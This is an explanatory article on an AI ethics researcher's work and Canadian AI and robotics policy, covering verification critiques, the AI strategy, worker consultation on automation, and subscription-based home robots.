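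Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that such methods can make accountability worse. They presented the paper in Montréal in June 2026 at FAccT, a major conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Researchers have to make simplifying assumptions to turn a governance problem into one that a computer can check. Paris, Moon and Guo contend that existing methods share unexamined assumptions, which lead to systematic fallacies and leave loopholes that dishonest developers can exploit. People may then trust a company because its proof is valid, although the proof doesn't establish what they care about.

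The loan company's proof, for example, could be mathematically flawless even if the company had chosen an easy test, or if the bank's real applicants were nothing like the people in the data. A regulator who read "verified, 95% accurate" might stop asking questions before discovering either problem.

There seems to be no published reply yet. A defender of these methods could say that a narrow proof is still better than a company's word, and that no cryptographer promised it would settle whether a system is fair. That is reasonable if buyers and regulators understand how narrow the proof is, but if they don't, better cryptography won't resolve the objection.

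The criticism comes from people who want the field to succeed. The paper calls for a mix of technical and non-technical verification. Paris is writing a doctorate on verifiable AI in a joint programme between McGill and Université Paris Cité, and is particularly interested in cryptographic techniques. Moon and Guo are two of her four supervisors. She holds an Obvia scholarship and helps run a reading group on AI governance at Mila, so her work connects the lab to Obvia and Mila more practically than Moon's own memberships do.

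### Audit reports, shops and a croissant

In another of the lab's projects, Moon, Jocelyn Wong and the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure set out to establish what makes an AI ethics audit report "thoughtful". The RAISE lab says consultancies now sell these audits without an agreed standard, and worries that clients may feel reassured even when the work is poor. The lab has described the project's aim but lists no results, so for now it shows only that they collaborated.

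The IVADO-funded retail project ran from April 2020 to March 2022. Saibal Ray was the principal investigator, working with Moon, Maxime Cohen and James Clark. They wanted to use AI to guide customers towards healthy food in a convenience store while respecting their privacy, both in the shop and online. They hoped this would make the population healthier, lower healthcare costs and make food businesses more competitive.

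Those aims can conflict, since a shop may earn more from crisps than from apples. The project also raises a question about autonomy that privacy safeguards do not settle, because a system that stores no personal data can still steer people without their noticing. The subject suits Moon, but the grant shows only that IVADO thought the question worth funding, not that shoppers ate better.

In Moon's croissant experiment, a robot handled food in front of customers, who don't see much of the automation in food production. The researchers looked at how people perceived the food, the service and the brand. Separating the three is useful because a customer might enjoy the croissant and still think less of the bakery. Mila lists the study among Moon's publications without naming a shop or business partner, so it would be premature to count it as a collaboration with a Montréal company.

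## Work on Canadian AI policy

Moon was advising the federal government before McGill announced her appointment. On 14 May 2019, the Government of Canada (2019) launched its Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and listed her among the 15 members as director of the Open Roboethics Institute (ORI), the think tank she had founded. She served until 2021.

### The Advisory Council

The government asked the council how Canada could build on its strengths in AI, find economic growth that would benefit everyone and keep the technology in line with Canadian values. The council's most specific task was to set up a working group on how to make money from Canadian-owned AI and data analytics. It was also asked to support Canada's work on AI at the G7, the OECD and similar bodies.

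Yoshua Bengio co-chaired the council with Foteini Agrafioti, chief science officer of the Royal Bank of Canada. Marc-Antoine Dilhac was also a member, so Moon served with two of the people behind the Montréal Declaration, which had been released five months earlier. Five of the 15 members came from companies. Moon, Dilhac and the law professors Ian Kerr and Teresa Scassa were the obvious choices for questions of ethics and law.

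None of this shows what Moon recommended. Under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, members serve as volunteers and in a personal capacity, and both the council and the department must approve the council's reports before publication. Any report published under those terms is therefore a joint text cleared by a government department, and Moon's seat on the council is not enough to credit Moon with any line of it.

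### Psychological harm and Bill C-27

In June 2022 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27, which included the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The Act would have required developers of "high-impact" AI systems to reduce the risks of harm and biased output. Harm included damage to psychological well-being, according to The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work*.

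Psychological harm is difficult to write into law. A robot that breaks someone's arm has plainly harmed them, but it's much less clear whether a chatbot has harmed a teenager who feels worse after months of talking to it. Legislators would have to decide how serious the distress must be, how long it must last and how much of it the system must have caused.

In spring 2023, ISED commissioned Mila to run a workshop on what psychological harm, impact and influence could mean under the bill. Mila brought together experts from several fields to review existing research and identify gaps. Shalaleh Rismani, Moon's long-standing collaborator, led the resulting scoping review, a study that maps the research on a subject. Mila credits Rismani but does not mention Moon or the RAISE lab, so the review connects one of the lab's researchers to the government but was not a lab project.

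Mila published the findings, but the bill they were meant to inform never became law. It died with every other pending bill when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* attributes the failure to the drafters' omissions, which led to extensive criticism and delay. Some critics interviewed by The Logic wanted the Act to cover workers' rights and harm to groups as well as individuals.

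The subject came up again in June 2026, when the government introduced a bill to regulate chatbots after a school shooting that left nine people dead. OpenAI had acknowledged that it did not report the suspect's troubling ChatGPT messages to the police. Cheng reported for Reuters that the bill would require chatbots to include crisis intervention steps when users discuss suicide or self-harm. This requirement addresses one kind of psychological harm, but nothing links the bill to Rismani's review.

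### The October 2025 consultation

ISED's next request for advice was open to everyone. In October 2025 it ran a 30-day "national sprint" to collect ideas for a new AI strategy. More than 11,300 members of the public responded, and a task force of 28 experts delivered 32 reports, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Among respondents who gave details about themselves, 35% worked in IT and 25% in professional, scientific and technical services, so they were not representative of Canada's population.

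Fung argues in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the government treated AI as an industry to promote and asked almost nothing about harm. Fung works for OpenMedia, a digital rights group that joined more than 160 organisations and experts in an open letter opposing the hasty process. OpenMedia also surveyed its community in August 2025, and the 3,020 respondents were more concerned about AI's risks than enthusiastic about its benefits. One would expect this from supporters of a digital rights group, so the survey is weak evidence of what Canadians in general think.

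The government's summary of the consultation, published in February 2026, does include public-interest concerns. Respondents called for transparent governance and risk-based regulation, some proposed independent audits, and many insisted that AI should augment workers rather than replace them. Fung's complaint about the process still seems fair, because a company with policy staff can respond within thirty days more easily than a tenants' association can.

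 ORI tried to widen participation a little by holding a community roundtable on the consultation, according to the Open Roboethics Institute.

### A submission about robots and jobs

Moon took part through ORI rather than the RAISE lab. *How Canada Should Navigate the Tension Between Jobs and AI-Driven Automation* advised ISED that employers should involve workers before they choose a robot. Rismani and Moon wrote the paper with Shane Saunderson of McMaster University and Hallie Siegel, chief executive of the Canadian Robotics Council.

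The University of Toronto's Robotics Institute launched that council in 2022 with partners in industry, government and academia to represent Canadian robotics nationally, according to the university's *Shaping the future of Canada's robotics-fueled economic development*. Moon has co-chaired its Research and Training Committee, according to McGill University. Because the council promotes robotics, its role in writing the plea to give workers more say over robots makes the plea harder to dismiss as hostility to the technology.

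The evidence came from two roundtables that ORI held at the council's symposium in 2024 and 2025. Participants from industry, unions and universities agreed that automation projects often disappoint when organisations lack the time, structure and culture to involve the people whose jobs will change. Companies abandon the projects or gain little productivity, and workers end up worse off. Most organisations had no formal process for consulting workers. Many offered them only training after installation, when the important decisions had been made, and firms often didn't know who should speak for the workforce.

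The paper also explains why ordinary digital training is a poor model for teaching people to work with robots. An employer can install Excel on a hundred computers and let people practise, but a mobile robot that drives among warehouse staff requires different safety training from a robot that paints cars behind a barrier, and both are expensive to practise on.

This is useful testimony, but it can't show how often automation fails because workers weren't consulted. The submission gives no number of participants, and people who attend a robotics symposium to discuss workers probably already think workers matter. A company that consults its staff may also be better managed in other ways.

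One of Rismani and colleagues' three proposals was for governments to create and support "automation stewards", workers trained to guide the use of robots from the earliest stages. Before a warehouse bought robots, for example, a steward could ask whether they would force pickers to work faster, and insist on a trial in one aisle. The submission doesn't specify who would choose the stewards or whether they could stop a purchase, and stewards would change very little if management appointed them and could ignore them.

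They also wanted shared places where companies, workers and researchers could test robots together. Their model was a network of eight "Living Labs" that helps Canadian startups test digital technology in realistic conditions, with $45 million in federal support. The labs would begin examining effects on jobs and well-being as well as whether the technology works. They recommended structuring the discussions with ORI's own ethics toolkit, which took 20 hours to apply at the Montréal startup. Small companies may struggle to find that time, since the submission describes them as short of resources for consulting workers.

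Finally, they asked for pilots of different economic arrangements. Governments could tie grants or tax incentives to worker engagement and job satisfaction, or try profit-sharing and joint committees of workers and managers. This is the most ambitious part of the submission because it concerns who gets the money from automation, whereas a steward can make a robot safer and more pleasant to work with without raising anyone's wages.

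### Robotics in "AI for All"

The Government of Canada launched its new strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) makes manufacturing and robotics one of five priority sectors, citing labour shortages, the return of production from abroad and defence needs. Its main target is to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034.

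Some of the language is close to the submission's. The strategy promises "pro-worker" industrial AI that augments people's expertise, and holds that workers should help shape how their workplaces adopt AI. The commitments are much less specific:

| Proposal in the submission | Closest match in the strategy | What the strategy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Automation stewards | Workers should have a "voice" in adoption; more training for mid-career workers | Any steward role |
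| Shared test sites for robots | Funding and advice for small businesses that adopt AI | Sites where workers and companies test robots together |
| Pilots of profit-sharing and worker oversight | Gains should reach "paychecks, not just profits"; Workforce Alliances that include unions | Any profit-sharing pilot or workplace committee |

The Workforce Alliances are the closest thing to a new institution for workers. They will bring governments, employers, unions and colleges together to identify skills gaps and coordinate training and investment. That lets unions take part in discussions about a whole sector, but it wouldn't help a warehouse worker who objects to a particular robot.

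Even the similar language is weak evidence that Moon and her co-authors influenced the strategy. Many other respondents had also asked for AI that augments workers, and unions were already concerned about wages without ORI. A distinctive idea such as the automation steward would have been better evidence of influence, but the strategy doesn't include it.

The strategy also reports that 78% of firms that have not adopted AI told Statistics Canada they don't see how it would benefit their goods or services. The figure covers AI in general rather than robots, but it complicates the submission's diagnosis by suggesting that many employers never reach the stage where workers' distrust could make a project fail. Stewards would help companies that are already considering robots.

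The Montréal Declaration appears in the strategy as an example of Canada's past leadership in AI governance. None of the planned actions refers to the Declaration's principles.

### The case against rented robots

Three months later Moon criticised the strategy for not addressing who controls a robot after someone buys it. The editorial *The Danger of "Rosie the Rental"* (Davis and Moon, 2026), which Moon wrote with a doctoral candidate, is named after the robot maid in the cartoon *The Jetsons*.

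Davis and Moon begin their argument with how companies plan to sell home robots. Some upcoming models come with monthly subscriptions that could cost hundreds of dollars. A customer may own the hardware but not the software that makes it move, and may have no right to repair the robot, resell it or keep using it once the company ends support. They compare this to hiring a live-in caregiver through an agency. Once the caregiver has become essential, the agency triples the monthly price and allows only appliances from its partner brand.

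If the fee had been $300 a month, it would now be $900, or $7,200 more a year. The family could switch to another provider in a competitive market, but an elderly parent may have spent two years getting used to this robot, and a rival's would have to learn the kitchen and the medication schedule from scratch. The company can charge more because switching is so unpleasant. Davis and Moon grant that subscriptions lower the initial cost and pay for updates, so banning them would probably hurt some of the people the ban was meant to protect.

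They also note that most robotics firms rely on a few large foreign providers, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for the foundation models that help robots understand speech, recognise objects and plan. If a provider raises its prices or withdraws access, the manufacturer may have to stop selling the robot or pass the cost on to the family, which has never dealt with either company.

The strategy covers part of this problem. It describes how foreign models can give others leverage over Canada and how closed systems risk lock-in, but only as dangers to countries and organisations, not to a household with a robot in the kitchen. It also supports open-source AI, which could help a manufacturer that can run a model on its own equipment, but the manufacturer could still triple the fee.

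The last part of Davis and Moon's argument is that there are few reliable ways to test a robot's safety from end to end, meaning the model, software, machine and home together. A company that can't inspect the model inside its robot may still be liable when the robot injures someone. The lab's audit review supports them, since it found few measures aimed at how a system's parts work together, but it isn't independent confirmation because Davis and Moon wrote it too.

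Such tests are harder in homes. In another study that Mila lists among Moon's publications, 90 students from Mexico considered how a domestic robot should behave towards people who use it daily but don't own it. Their answers depended on the context, people's roles and their relationships, and owners and other users could disagree. A robot could pass every test of its motors and still do something that someone in the home finds intolerable. The strategy's $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute will help it evaluate AI models, but that is only part of testing a home robot.

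Davis and Moon present Canadian robotics firms as a better example. They write that all the firms they had spoken to over the past year "in large part" shared a safety-first culture and used tried-and-tested, locally developed machine learning instead of foundation models. The editorial does not give the number of firms, which makes it hard to judge how strong this evidence is. Few companies would also tell an AI ethics researcher that they don't care much about safety.

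If Canadian manufacturers do avoid foundation models, then foreign AI providers don't yet have much power over them. The danger comes instead from imported robots and the pressure on Canadian firms to catch up. Davis and Moon mention that pressure but propose no specific rule to deal with it, such as a limit on price increases or a requirement that a robot keep its basic functions when a subscription ends.

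### Access to the best robots from any country

Ryan Gariepy, chair of the Canadian Robotics Council, worries more about Canada having too few robots. In the summer of 2026, the United States banned new foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids. Companies that want an exception have to explain why they don't already manufacture in the US and submit a plan to start. *Trump's ban on foreign robots has Canada's tech leaders worried* (Smith, 2026) reported Gariepy's view that the ban would make it harder for Canadian companies to grow unless Canada itself used more robots.

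He saw this as an opportunity because Canadian businesses could still buy the best robots "from everybody", while American ones could not, and Canadian manufacturers could measure their products against the strongest competition. He had similarly argued in an interview with Scott, in *Q&A*, that wider adoption of robots would also allow for more Canadian robotics companies.

Gariepy made his argument in response to the American ban, a month before Davis and Moon's editorial appeared. It is stronger for factories than for homes. A car-parts manufacturer can compare suppliers from five countries, negotiate a ten-year service contract and pay a lawyer to read it. Open access gives that buyer more bargaining power. A family has the same choice of suppliers when it signs up, but much less once a parent depends on the robot.

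Canada could accept both arguments by letting in robots from everywhere and regulating the contracts, but a Canadian robot with Canadian software may still depend on foreign parts. Smith also interviewed Hadley Fox, co-founder of the startup TP7 AI Robotics, which buys much of its hardware overseas, including from China. Fox said his company could not match Chinese suppliers' prices.

### The IVADO project on regulation

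Moon's current IVADO-funded project is about how AI regulation affects Canadian robotics. It appears to be "Filling the governance gaps in embodied AI for Canada", which IVADO's *Implementation science and responsible governance* lists as ongoing. "Embodied AI" means AI in a physical machine. Moon's collaborators include Pierre Larouche of the Université de Montréal, who is also working on a toolkit for experiments in AI governance.

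Neither IVADO nor McGill reports any results yet. The project could test the editorial's claim about Canadian firms by publishing how many it interviewed, how it chose them and how many use foundation models. It could also ask the other firms why they don't, since their reasons may affect how long they keep avoiding these models. A firm that considers them unsafe may hold out under commercial pressure, while one that finds them too slow for its robots will probably switch as soon as a faster one comes out.
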